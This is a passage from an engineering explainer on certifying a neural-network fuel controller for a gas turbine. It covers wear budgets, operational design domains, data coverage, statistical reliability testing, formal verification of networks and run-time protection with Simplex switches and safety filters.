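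Wide error bounds also reduce the range in which the network can operate. At an estimated acceleration of 4, the backup would have to take over at 99.1 percent instead of 100.8 percent, even on days when the valve works perfectly. Measuring the valve more accurately would let the network use some of that range without any change to its weights.

### Damage as a state with a budget

The recoverable set described so far protects only the turbine's present state. Engineers can include wear in the envelope by treating accumulated damage as another state variable.

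In a spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues, four variables describe the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to a target, and a fifth is the remaining fuel, which falls whenever the thrusters fire and must never go below zero. The backup sets consist of states in which the spacecraft can stay at a safe distance from the target without using fuel, either by keeping a fixed position relative to the target or by following a natural orbit around it.

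For the turbine disk, the extra variable would be the damage sum *D* from Miner's rule, which starts at 0 and requires retirement at 1. After flight *k*,

D(k) = D(k − 1) + d(k),

where *d*(*k*) is the damage done during that flight. Unlike the spacecraft, the turbine has no way of running that leaves this variable unchanged. If the only rule is *D* ≤ 1, the sole state it can stay in forever is standing still. The rule also permits a network to use up the disk in half the planned time, as long as it stops when *D* reaches 1.

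A budget that grows with each flight avoids both problems. The example disk has an approved life of 20,000 flights, so an ordinary flight may use 1/20,000 of the total. The rule could be

D(k) ≤ (k + 200)/20,000,

where the 200 is a reserve, measured in ordinary flights. Running under the old controller, which does exactly one flight's worth of damage per flight, now keeps the turbine within its budget indefinitely, or at least until the disk retires. The old controller can therefore serve as the backup for wear. Even if the network uses the whole reserve, the disk retires at 19,800 flights, only 1 percent early.

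The wear limit needs its own version of the delay term, because shutting down also causes wear. Suppose an emergency shutdown from full power does as much damage as three ordinary flights, or two more than the flight would normally cause. The network must then hand over when it has used 198 of the 200 flights in reserve. The damage count must also include any unfinished cycle, at the largest size it could plausibly reach, because stopping the turbine completes the cycle.

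The network with the 5 percent larger stress range would cause 1.48 times the ordinary damage per flight, so it would use up 198 flights of reserve in about 410 flights. The operator would then have to return to the old controller or restrict the network until its damage rate fell.

Each critical point on the disk needs its own damage sum, and adding three of these sums to a grid with 100 points per variable would multiply its size by a million. Damage has almost no effect on how the rotor accelerates until the disk is close to failure, so engineers can leave it out of the grid and check the damage budget separately, before each flight and after each completed cycle. They still have to check how the backup affects both speed and damage, because a backup that cuts fuel more sharply enlarges the recoverable set for speed but also cools the rim faster and may use more of the disk's life.

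### Writing down the operational design domain

EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance for applicants, provides the most detailed framework in aviation for describing where a learned component may operate. The operational domain states the conditions in which the whole system should work as intended. The operational design domain covers only the part that contains the learned model, in enough detail to guide the collection of training data. This second term can confuse readers from the car industry, where it normally refers to the whole vehicle.

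An applicant lists the parameters of the operational design domain, gives each one a range, and traces each to the corresponding system-level parameter where there is one. Some parameters exist only at the level of the learned component, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. The range for the learned component is often narrower than the range for the system. In exceptional cases it may be wider, if data from outside the system's range improve the model. Specialists then check whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

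For the example turbine, part of the specification might look like this.

| Quantity | Turbine as a whole | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −20 to 45 °C | −10 to 40 °C |
| Fuel | Natural gas or diesel | Natural gas |
| Speed sensors | At least one working | Both working |
| Rotor speed | Up to 105 percent | Up to 107 percent, using simulated data above 103 percent |
| Rotor acceleration | Up to 8 percent per second | Up to 4 percent per second |

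*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through a full example from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The example is PYCASX, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Conventional systems look up the recommendation in a table too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. PYCASX compresses the table using neural networks, with one set for vertical manoeuvres and another for horizontal ones.

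Werner and colleagues began with a description of how pilots would use the system. They used it to derive an operational domain that includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots, and satellite positioning, but excludes adverse weather. They then divided the system into functions to identify the parts that would contain a neural network, and wrote a separate operational design domain for each of those parts.

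This last step changed the variables as well as the ranges. The vertical network needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, not the altitudes themselves. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system looks 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft approaching each other at these rates could close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so the range for the altitude difference is −10,000 to 10,000 feet. Each entry in the specification also has space for the sensor that supplies the value and for the distribution of values.

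By their count, the horizontal network's specification has 16 attributes, while a specification for the same kind of system by MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, has six. The shorter specification omits the type of aircraft, so the data set could include helicopters. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, although this can change which manoeuvre is best.

Adding attributes does not guarantee a better description of real conditions. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time and the positioning error to zero, as some earlier research had done for reaction time. They left most distributions blank because these depend on data not yet collected. The zero reaction time is the more worrying simplification. In the turbine formula, a zero delay would raise the highest permitted speed at an acceleration of 4 from 100.8 to 101.2 percent, and a real delay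 would then carry the rotor past the trip.

Their table format also can't make the range of one attribute depend on the value of another, or express limits that change over time. EASA's concept of the operational design domain allows such dependence, and a turbine needs it. A table that lists speeds up to 102.5 percent and accelerations up to 4 on separate lines permits both at once, which gives a predicted peak of 104.9 percent, far above the trip setpoint. Engineers could limit speed to 100.8 percent at all times, but this would waste much of the turbine's range when it is running steadily. It is better to keep the table for conditions such as temperature and fuel, and add the peak formula as a separate constraint.

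### Checking data coverage in many dimensions

Once engineers have documented the operational design domain, they need to check that the training data cover it. EASA distinguishes completeness (whether the data have gaps) from representativeness (whether values occur in the right proportions).

One way to look for gaps is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, or hypercubes, and count the data points in each. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million boxes. A turbine that records its state 20 times a second produces 10 million points in about 139 hours, an average of ten per box. The average is misleading because successive points are almost identical and steady running puts nearly all of them into a few boxes. Many of the other boxes may be empty. Some represent impossible combinations, such as maximum speed with no fuel at a steady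 load, and an engineer has to justify leaving those empty. With ten parameters there are 10 billion boxes, and the same data could fill at most a thousandth of them.

Principal component analysis is a rougher check. It finds the directions in which the data vary most and projects the points onto two or three of them, so that an engineer can look for clusters and gaps on a plot. But the projection can hide a gap. In a turbine, speed, fuel flow and gas temperature tend to rise together and would dominate the plot. Acceleration might contribute little to the overall variation, so an engineer could miss that the data contain no fast accelerations at high speed, where recovery is hardest.

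For single parameters such as air temperature, standard statistical tests can compare the distribution in the data with the one expected in service. But a data set can match on every parameter separately and still miss combinations of them. For example, it may include many hot days and many high speeds, but no high speeds on hot days. Other methods that EASA lists compare whole samples from two data sets, or train a discriminator to estimate whether a data set comes from the intended distribution. EASA expects engineers to use several of these methods and to rely heavily on expert judgement.

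Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If the turbine spends one second in every 100,000 above 102 percent, 10 million representative points include only about 100 from that region. Training on so few could leave the network unreliable there. Engineers can add simulated or deliberately provoked cases, but the data set then no longer has the proportions found in service. Its average error would not match the average error in operation unless they weighted the cases to restore those proportions. This is one reason to keep the test data separate. EASA wants the test set to share no points with the training data and ideally to come from real operation, with synthetic data where needed, such as near or beyond the edge of the flight envelope.

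Nobody can fill every box, so it makes sense to decide which gaps matter most. For the turbine, engineers could sort the data by the distance between the predicted peak and the trip, and require far more points where it is less than 1 percentage point than where it is 10. They could then check temperature, load and fuel conditions within each group. This would put most of the data where the backup has the least room to recover from a wrong command, though it would not guarantee correct commands between the points.

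## Testing and proving the controller before it runs

Even dense training data can't guarantee a correct fuel command between the data points, so engineers need evidence about the finished network. They can run it for a long time and count its failures, or try to prove that certain failures are impossible. They can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and rely on other equipment to protect the turbine. The turbine's numbers in this section are illustrative.

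Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, compare these options for military aircraft. If the network's commands go straight to the aircraft, engineers have to verify the network itself. If a safety filter checks every command, they have to verify the filter too, but may only need to verify simpler properties of the network. They found two criteria, in two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria, that would be hard to meet for a complex network without such a filter. One concerns hazards that software contributes to, and the filter helps only with those it was designed to prevent. For example, a filter on the turbine's rotor speed would not protect against the flame going out.

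Run-time protection seems to make the required failure rates much easier to demonstrate. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the backup fails to correct one such error in 10,000. The combined failure rate is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, but only if the two failures are independent. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can demonstrate independence at such low rates. They were writing about separately programmed versions of the same software, but the turbine has a similar problem because a faulty speed sensor could give wrong readings to both the network and the backup.

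### How many hours without a failure

Butler and Finelli start with a program that receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability *p*. Its failure rate is λ = *Kp* per hour, and the chance of no failures in *n* hours is very nearly

e^(−λn).

After *n* hours without a failure, engineers want to know how high λ could still be. The usual choice is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

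e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The table shows what it means for the turbine, where a failure is any time the network's commands would drive the rotor to its trip speed.

| Failure rate to demonstrate (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One turbine running nonstop | 100 turbines, each running 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
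| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4.5 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,750 years |

A good network can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a tenth of the 10⁻⁵ target, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300,000 hours. After one failure, the engineers would need about 474,000 hours in total to support the same bound. Salako and Zhao (2022) also find, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

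Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote about this problem in 1990 because of the 10⁻⁹ requirement for some aircraft equipment. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, deals with it. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

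The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1 percent of the 300,000 hours were on very hot days, the engineers have only 3,000 hot hours, enough to bound the failure rate at 10⁻³ per hot hour. At a site where 10 percent of hours are that hot, failures on hot days alone could reach 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the original bound.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The same applies to the turbine whenever the backup takes over. Salako and Muhammad also find that records which omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously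 optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They consider independence between successive decisions approximate at best.

### Simulation and searching for failures

Simulation can produce enough hours. If 1,000 simulated turbines each run 100 times faster than real time, they complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years, and 10,000 would take about four months. A small neural network on a modern processor needs far less than the 50 milliseconds between the turbine's commands, so its tests can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster tests would help, because real-time systems tend to use all of their computers' capacity and a test then takes at least as long as normal operation. That was a reasonable assumption for the flight computers of their time.

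The harder problem is that these hours test only the simulated turbine. If the simulator omits one way the fuel valve can stick, none of the 3 billion hours will test for it. Engineers also choose how often the load drops or a sensor drifts in the simulation, and the measured failure rate depends on those choices.

Targeted tests can reduce the hours of testing needed. Suppose the network can cause an overspeed only during a sudden drop in load, which happens once in 10,000 hours. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour then corresponds to one failure in 100,000 drops, and 300,000 simulated drops without a failure would support that rate. At one minute per drop, the tests would take 5,000 hours even in real time. But they provide no evidence that load drops are the only danger. A more general method, importance sampling, runs rare and dangerous cases more often than they occur in service, then gives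 each result less weight to compensate. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need detailed data or validated models.

Engineers can also use an optimisation program to look for the inputs that make the network perform worst. This is a good way to find failures, but if the program finds none, engineers have no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound, because they don't know how much of the input space the program has effectively covered.

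### Why retraining restarts the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. This severely restricts reliability claims for a network that engineers retrain often. The fleet of 100 turbines accumulates about 67,000 hours a month, which supports a failure rate bound of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If engineers released a new version every month, the count of hours would restart each time and the fleet would never reach a bound of 10⁻⁵.

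Reliability growth models are meant to avoid restarting the tests after each correction by extrapolating from a series of corrected versions. Butler and Finelli apply one to a program whose probability of failing on an input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. By the fitted trend, the program's failure probability for a ten-hour mission would reach 10⁻⁹ after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The model suits a neural network even less well, because retraining changes many weights at once and may introduce new errors while correcting old ones.

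A less drastic option is to give the old evidence partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much credit is justified when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, an assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that to about 89.9 percent, as would roughly 120 more failure-free summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial assumptions limit the result.

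The car's software stays the same in this example, and extending the method to software updates is future work. For a retrained turbine network, the engineers would need a good reason to be 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. A lower average error would not be enough, because the new version could still be worse in the rare states that matter most.

### Proving bounds layer by layer

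A trained network is a known formula, so engineers can calculate bounds on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks use nodes called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network whose input *s* is a scaled speed error between 0 and 1. It has two hidden nodes:

A = max(0, s), B = max(0, 2s − 1), output = A − B.

Suppose the output is extra fuel in percent and must stay between 0 and 0.6. The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. *A* and *B* each lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method allows for *A* = 0 and *B* = 1 at the same time. That can't happen, since both depend on the same *s*.

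A better method keeps the formula for each node and splits the input range where a node switches on. For *s* up to 0.5, *B* is zero and the output is *s*. Above 0.5, the output is *s* − (2*s* − 1), or 1 − *s*. In both halves the output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the requirement holds for every *s*, including untested values.

Splitting is difficult because a network with 64 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off nodes, or about 18 billion billion. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them. Branch-and-bound tools calculate rough bounds for a region and split it further only if those bounds are too loose. Other tools give each node whose state is uncertain a yes-or-no variable and pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Both approaches can still take exponential time in the worst case.

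### From ACAS Xu to current tools

The best-known early test for network verifiers was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Like the PYCASX system described earlier, a prototype replaced a very large lookup table with neural networks. It used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks, including that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was nearby, straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours or days.

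Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. All tools read the same standard file formats for networks and requirements, so a turbine manufacturer could give one network to two independently written verifiers, which would help reveal a bug in either.

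### Checking the network together with the machine

The ACAS Xu properties concerned individual networks, so proving them did not show that the whole system would prevent collisions. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed the prototype networks together with a model of the two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line, and still found cases that ended in a collision.

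For the turbine, engineers might prove that the network always reduces fuel above 102 percent speed. But the valve, the hot gas and the load also affect whether the rotor stays below 103.2 percent. Closed-loop reachability analysis accounts for them. The software starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, uses a model of the turbine to bound the states that could follow, and repeats. Each step tends to overestimate the set a little. At 2 percent per step, the set would be about 50 times too wide after 200 steps, or ten seconds of operation.

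Engineers can avoid this growth by finding a set of states that the turbine never leaves under the network's control, like the safe set defined earlier. A proof for one step then covers all later steps.

A Lyapunov function is one kind of proof certificate for such a set. It measures distance from a target state and must fall at every step until the machine reaches it. If speed alone described the rotor, the function could be V = (N − 100)². A rotor that starts at 102 percent has V = 4, and since V can't rise, the speed stays between 98 and 102 percent. A barrier function is less restrictive because it only has to rule out the rotor leaving the set, so the rotor could move freely inside.

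In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) find Lyapunov functions for implicit networks, whose hidden nodes can feed into each other in a loop. The equations for such a loop might have no solution, or several, so they first check that there is exactly one. It is enough that the absolute values of the loop weights into each node sum to less than 1. They then search for a Lyapunov function by solving a matrix inequality, which is a routine computation once the network is fixed.

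Their certified example has a single state variable, which would grow by 20 percent per step without control. The certified upper bound on the running penalty for errors and control effort is about 21 percent above the exact value. In a second example, with two state variables and a limit on the command, a neural controller had a penalty of about 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best simple linear controller they found. They estimated the 1.36 from 200,000 simulated starting states and did not certify it. The theory requires a linear model of the machine, so for a turbine it would apply only near one operating point.

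### A learner and a verifier

For nonlinear machines, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, as Clement and colleagues do with the Hamilton-Jacobi function *V*. Their learner produces a *V*, a search program looks for counterexamples (states that *V* wrongly marks as safe), and the learner corrects *V* at those states. When several searches in a row find no counterexamples, an exact verifier checks the whole state space. It certifies *V*, returns a counterexample for more training, or fails to reach an answer.

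The table compares their results with those they got from a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, which searches only near known points. Coverage is the percentage of workable states that the certificate includes. They counted a state as workable if the backup kept the machine within its limits for 100 simulated steps.

| System | State variables | Run time (2026 method) | Coverage (2026 method) | Run time (2025 method) | Coverage (2025 method) |
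|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 minutes | 97% | 4 minutes | 97% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 21 minutes | 95% | 97 minutes | 94% |
| Small racing car | 4 | 29 minutes | 62% | No result in 150 minutes | None |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 33 minutes | 45% | 139 minutes | 46% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 29 minutes | 70% | 133 minutes | 49% |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. The certificate for the robot arm, which has six variables but a linear model, covers more of the workable states than the one for the pole and cart, which has four variables and a nonlinear model. The final exact check took about 3 to 70 seconds, so most of the time went into training and searching. The certificates were small networks with two layers of 32 ReLUs.

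Clement and colleagues also tried replacing the targeted search with random sampling. For the robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 rounds of training, while the targeted search needed about 2,100. Random tests may therefore miss important failures even with only six variables.

Low coverage is safe, but it might leave the network running too rarely to justify its cost. With 45 percent coverage, a turbine would have to hand control to its backup in more than half of the states from which the backup could still recover.

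### What a proof leaves out

The certificate for the racing car applies to a simplified linear model in which the free space on either side of the car stays constant. The proof treats the learned model as exact, so Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for its errors. Suppose a turbine's true speed after one step can differ from the prediction by up to 0.05 points, and *V* changes by at most 2 per point of speed. The true *V* could then be up to 0.1 higher than predicted, so engineers would have to prove that the predicted value is at most −0.1. They would still need evidence from the real turbine that the model's error never exceeds 0.05 points.

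Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because proofs usually assume exact numbers and computers round them. Calafiore and El Ghaoui rounded their certificate to four decimal places and checked it again with about 16 significant digits. The quantity that had to be zero or negative was −0.0000223, a small margin, but far larger than the likely rounding error. A turbine's control computer may round much more coarsely. If it stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, each weight can be off by about 0.004. A node with 100 inputs, each as large as 1, could then be off by about 0.4. Engineers therefore have to verify the version that will run. Agogino and colleagues ask for performance evidence on both the trained model and the executable version.

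The proof may also leave out sensor error by assuming that the network receives the true speed. A sensor system with an error of up to 0.54 percentage points can read 101.9 percent when the rotor is at 102.4 percent, and the network may then command more fuel than it would at the true speed. Engineers can account for this by treating the error as another input and proving the result for every reading within 0.54 points of the true speed. Each uncertain sensor adds a variable and makes the proof harder.

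Clement and colleagues left sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds out of the proof and tested them in simulation. With the certificate acting as a safety filter, the car completed all five runs without a collision. This result is encouraging, but five runs are too few to support a claim of high reliability. The exact 95 percent upper bound on the collision probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 percent per run. The approximation 3/*n* is too crude when *n* is 5.

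### What each kind of evidence supports

Agogino and colleagues also list records of requirements, data and training among the evidence for a learned component, but they do not say how much evidence is enough. The table shows how these kinds of evidence apply to the example turbine.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation | The failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour | Same version, same mix of conditions, and every failure recognised |
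| Simulation | The failure rate is low on the simulated turbine | The simulator includes the ways in which the real turbine can fail |
| Targeted search | Specific failures exist and need correction | None for a failure it finds, but a search that finds nothing gives no bound |
| Proof about the network alone | The fuel command stays within stated bounds for a whole range of inputs | The proof covers the weights and arithmetic of the installed version |
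| Closed-loop proof | The rotor stays below the trip speed from every state in a set | The model, delays and sensor errors stay within the assumed bounds |
| Records of requirements, data and training | The network was built for the stated conditions from suitable data | The records are accurate and the requirements are complete |
| Run-time protection | The turbine stays within its limits despite some wrong commands | The monitor and backup act in time and don't fail together with the network |

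## Enforcing the envelope while the machine runs

Run-time protection doesn't depend on the network being correct, but its monitor and backup controller must act before the machine leaves its recoverable set. One design switches to the backup when the network's next command would take the machine out of this set. The other, a safety filter, changes the command just enough to keep the machine in the set. The turbine numbers in this section are all illustrative.

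### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the switching design to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed it as Simplex. In this design, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, a simpler, well-verified controller stands by, and a switch selects which one is in control.

The idea has since become an industry standard for drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which engineers know as F3269-21. It may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. A power-station turbine is outside its scope, but the same architecture would fit one. The standard uses the term "complex function" for the part that lacks conventional evidence. This could be a neural network, or just a bought-in component whose source code nobody can inspect.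 Four trusted parts surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency, and supplies trusted data to the other three parts.
- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the machine, the complex function or both, and selects which controller's output to use.
- The recovery function is the backup. It generates commands intended to keep the machine in a safe state.
- The switch delivers the selected output to the machine.

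In the turbine, the input manager would compare the speed sensors, the monitor would predict the rotor's peak speed, and the conventional backup controller would be the recovery function. The switch would be the software that decides which controller's command reaches the fuel valve.

The monitor's trigger threshold has to be inside the bounds that the machine must stay within, so that the backup can act before the machine crosses them. If the machine does cross them, ASTM counts this as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if a bad command from the network led to it.

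A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the four parts. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, each part needs the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Aviation grades these levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. If setting the fuel flow were a level A function, the input manager, monitor, switch and backup would all have to meet level A, but the network would not. The backup may perform worse than the network, for example by burning more fuel, but it must work safely wherever the network operates.

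The standard's drafters also debated whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager before it reaches the monitor. The choice matters because a faulty calculation can make a network output "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Any test of whether this value is greater than 103.2 returns false, so a monitor that rejects commands only when the predicted peak is greater than 103.2 would accept the faulty command.

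### One decision, by a switch and by a filter

Suppose the rotor is at 100.5 percent speed and gaining 3 percentage points a second, and the network's command would hold that acceleration. The backup needs 0.1 second to take effect and can then lower the acceleration at 4 percent per second squared. If it took over now, the rotor would peak at

100.5 + 3 × 0.1 + 3²/(2 × 4) ≈ 101.9 percent.

This is well below the trip setpoint of 103.2 percent, so the present state is recoverable. The next state has to be recoverable too. In the Simplex algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor calculates the state that the network's command would produce and checks whether the backup could recover from there. Another 50 milliseconds at the same acceleration adds 0.15 points, which raises the predicted peak to 102.1 percent. That is still below the setpoint, so the monitor allows the command.

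Now suppose the rotor is at 101.7 percent with the same acceleration and the same command. If the monitor let the network's command through for one more step, the rotor would peak at 103.3 percent and the turbine would trip, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over immediately. The backup lowers the acceleration as fast as it can, and the rotor peaks at 103.1 percent after 0.85 second.

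A filter instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all u in U, subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i.

Here *u*_net is the network's command, *U* is the set of commands the hardware allows, and BCᵢ is the barrier condition for limit *i* when the machine is in state *x*. The solution is the permitted command nearest to *u*_net. If *u*_net already meets every condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

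The turbine has one command, the rate *u* at which the acceleration changes, and its barrier condition for speed is *u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*a* − 1). The filter therefore only has to cap *u* at the value on the right. At 101.7 percent, the rotor will be at 102.0 percent after the delay, so

h = 103.2 − 102.0 − 3²/(2 × 4) = 0.075.

With *γ* = 4 per second, the cap is 4 × (4 × 0.075/3 − 1) = −3.6. The network's command to hold the acceleration is *u* = 0, which is above the cap, so the filter replaces it with −3.6, nine-tenths of the backup's maximum rate.

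| | 100.5 percent, gaining 3 a second | 101.7 percent, gaining 3 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Peak if the backup takes over now | 101.9 | 103.1 |
| Peak if the network's command runs for one more step | 102.1 | 103.3 |
| Switch | Command passes | Backup lowers acceleration at 4 |
| Filter with *γ* = 4 | Command passes | Filter lowers acceleration at 3.6 |
| Filter with *γ* = 1 | Filter lowers acceleration at 2.3 | Filter lowers acceleration at 3.9 |

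With *γ* = 1, the filter intervenes in the first state too, although the backup could still take over later. Raising *γ* makes the filter act later and more abruptly. Acting early makes a filter somewhat more restrictive than a switch, as Hobbs and colleagues found when they compared the two on a simple model.

If the network keeps commanding the same acceleration, the filter with *γ* = 4 lets the rotor climb to just under 103.2 percent and stay there. This is safe in the equations, but on a real turbine a little electrical noise in the speed signal would trip the machine. Engineers should therefore design the filter for a lower limit, perhaps 102.9 percent.

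The switch is easier to verify because its output is always one of two commands. The filter can produce any command in between, so its safety depends on a valid barrier function, but it gives the machine smoother commands and leaves the network in partial control. The first edition of the ASTM standard, in 2017, followed the Simplex pattern, and the second also allows filters.

### Ways the protection can fail

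Sometimes the backup can't recover the machine. Nagarajan and colleagues require a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the machine safe, wherever the complex function operates. Where either falls short, designers must close the gap or forbid operation. The turbine has such a gap when it suddenly loses its whole load, and the overspeed trip has to close it.

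A backup can also fail to find a safe plan, particularly if it searches for a new one at each step. In a method Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor accepts a network command only after it has stored a plan that leads from the next state to safety. If the backup later finds no new plan, the machine follows the stored one. This works even if the backup is a neural network, because the monitor checks each plan before accepting it. On the turbine, however, a stored plan may be useless as soon as the load changes.

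If the monitor and the network share a sensor, one fault can make both fail. For example, if the speed sensor reads 2 points low when the rotor is at 102.5 percent, both receive 100.5. The monitor then calculates a peak of 101.9 percent and allows the command, but the true peak is 103.9 percent. ASTM's input manager may check independent measurements against each other using a model of the machine. For the turbine, it could compare the change in measured speed with the change that the fuel flow and load should cause. This would catch a frozen sensor, but detecting a constant 2-point error would require a second speed measurement, because the error doesn't affect the measured acceleration.

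Designers also have to decide in advance what happens when the input manager detects a fault. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, Auto GCAS, is not allowed to start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, because with wrong data about which way is up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling the protection is reasonable there because a pilot is flying. If a network is in control and the monitor loses its data, the system should also take control away from the network, either by switching to a backup that does not need the data or by shutting down.

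Rapid switching, or chatter, occurs when the backup moves the machine just inside the boundary, the switch returns control to the network, and the network immediately pushes the machine back out. With a decision every 50 milliseconds, control of the fuel valve could switch 20 times a second, which could wear out the valve. The usual remedy is to latch the switch, so that the backup keeps control until the machine meets a separate release condition. For the turbine, that condition might be a predicted peak below 102.5 percent for two seconds. Auto GCAS similarly holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A filter largely avoids chatter because its output changes smoothly.

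Needless intervention is a safety problem because people turn off equipment that interrupts them for no reason. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

The developers ran flight tests in 1995 to find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers compared these moments with the last instant at which a recovery would still clear the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before that instant, since an alert pilot would already have acted.

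The turbine has a similar measure. At 100.5 percent and an acceleration of 3, the predicted peak is about 1.3 points below the trip setpoint and rises by 3 points a second, so the network has about 0.4 second left. No human operator could judge so short an interval, so the engineers would have to choose the threshold from the known errors in the model and sensors. The acceptable balance also depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a fighter, where a false alarm can ruin a mission, with a lift door, where reopening unnecessarily is acceptable if it means the door never closes on someone.

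Delay uses up the margin. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard divided response time into the time needed to process sensor data, for the monitor and switch to decide, and for the recovery function to begin acting. In the turbine, these stages might take 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 seconds. If the monitor's computer is busy and misses one 50-millisecond step, rotor speed rises another 0.15 percentage points before the backup acts. From a starting speed of 101.7 percent, this raises the peak from 103.1 to 103.3 percent, which is enough to trip the turbine. Engineers therefore have to assume the longest response time the hardware can produce, and a filter that solves a large optimisation problem must be guaranteed to finish within a set time.

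Two limits may also conflict. Suppose the flame will go out if the controller lowers the acceleration at more than 2.5 percent per second squared. At 101.7 percent speed, the speed condition requires the controller to lower it at a rate of at least 3.6. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation has no solution, and the filter needs a predetermined response.

It is better to prevent the conflict, which engineers can do by using 2.5 instead of 4 when they calculate the peak. The backup must then take over at 101.1 percent when the acceleration is 3, instead of about 101.7, and from there it can respect both limits. Rowanhill and colleagues ask for mathematical evidence that a filter can satisfy all its barrier conditions together, since separate evidence for each would miss such conflicts.

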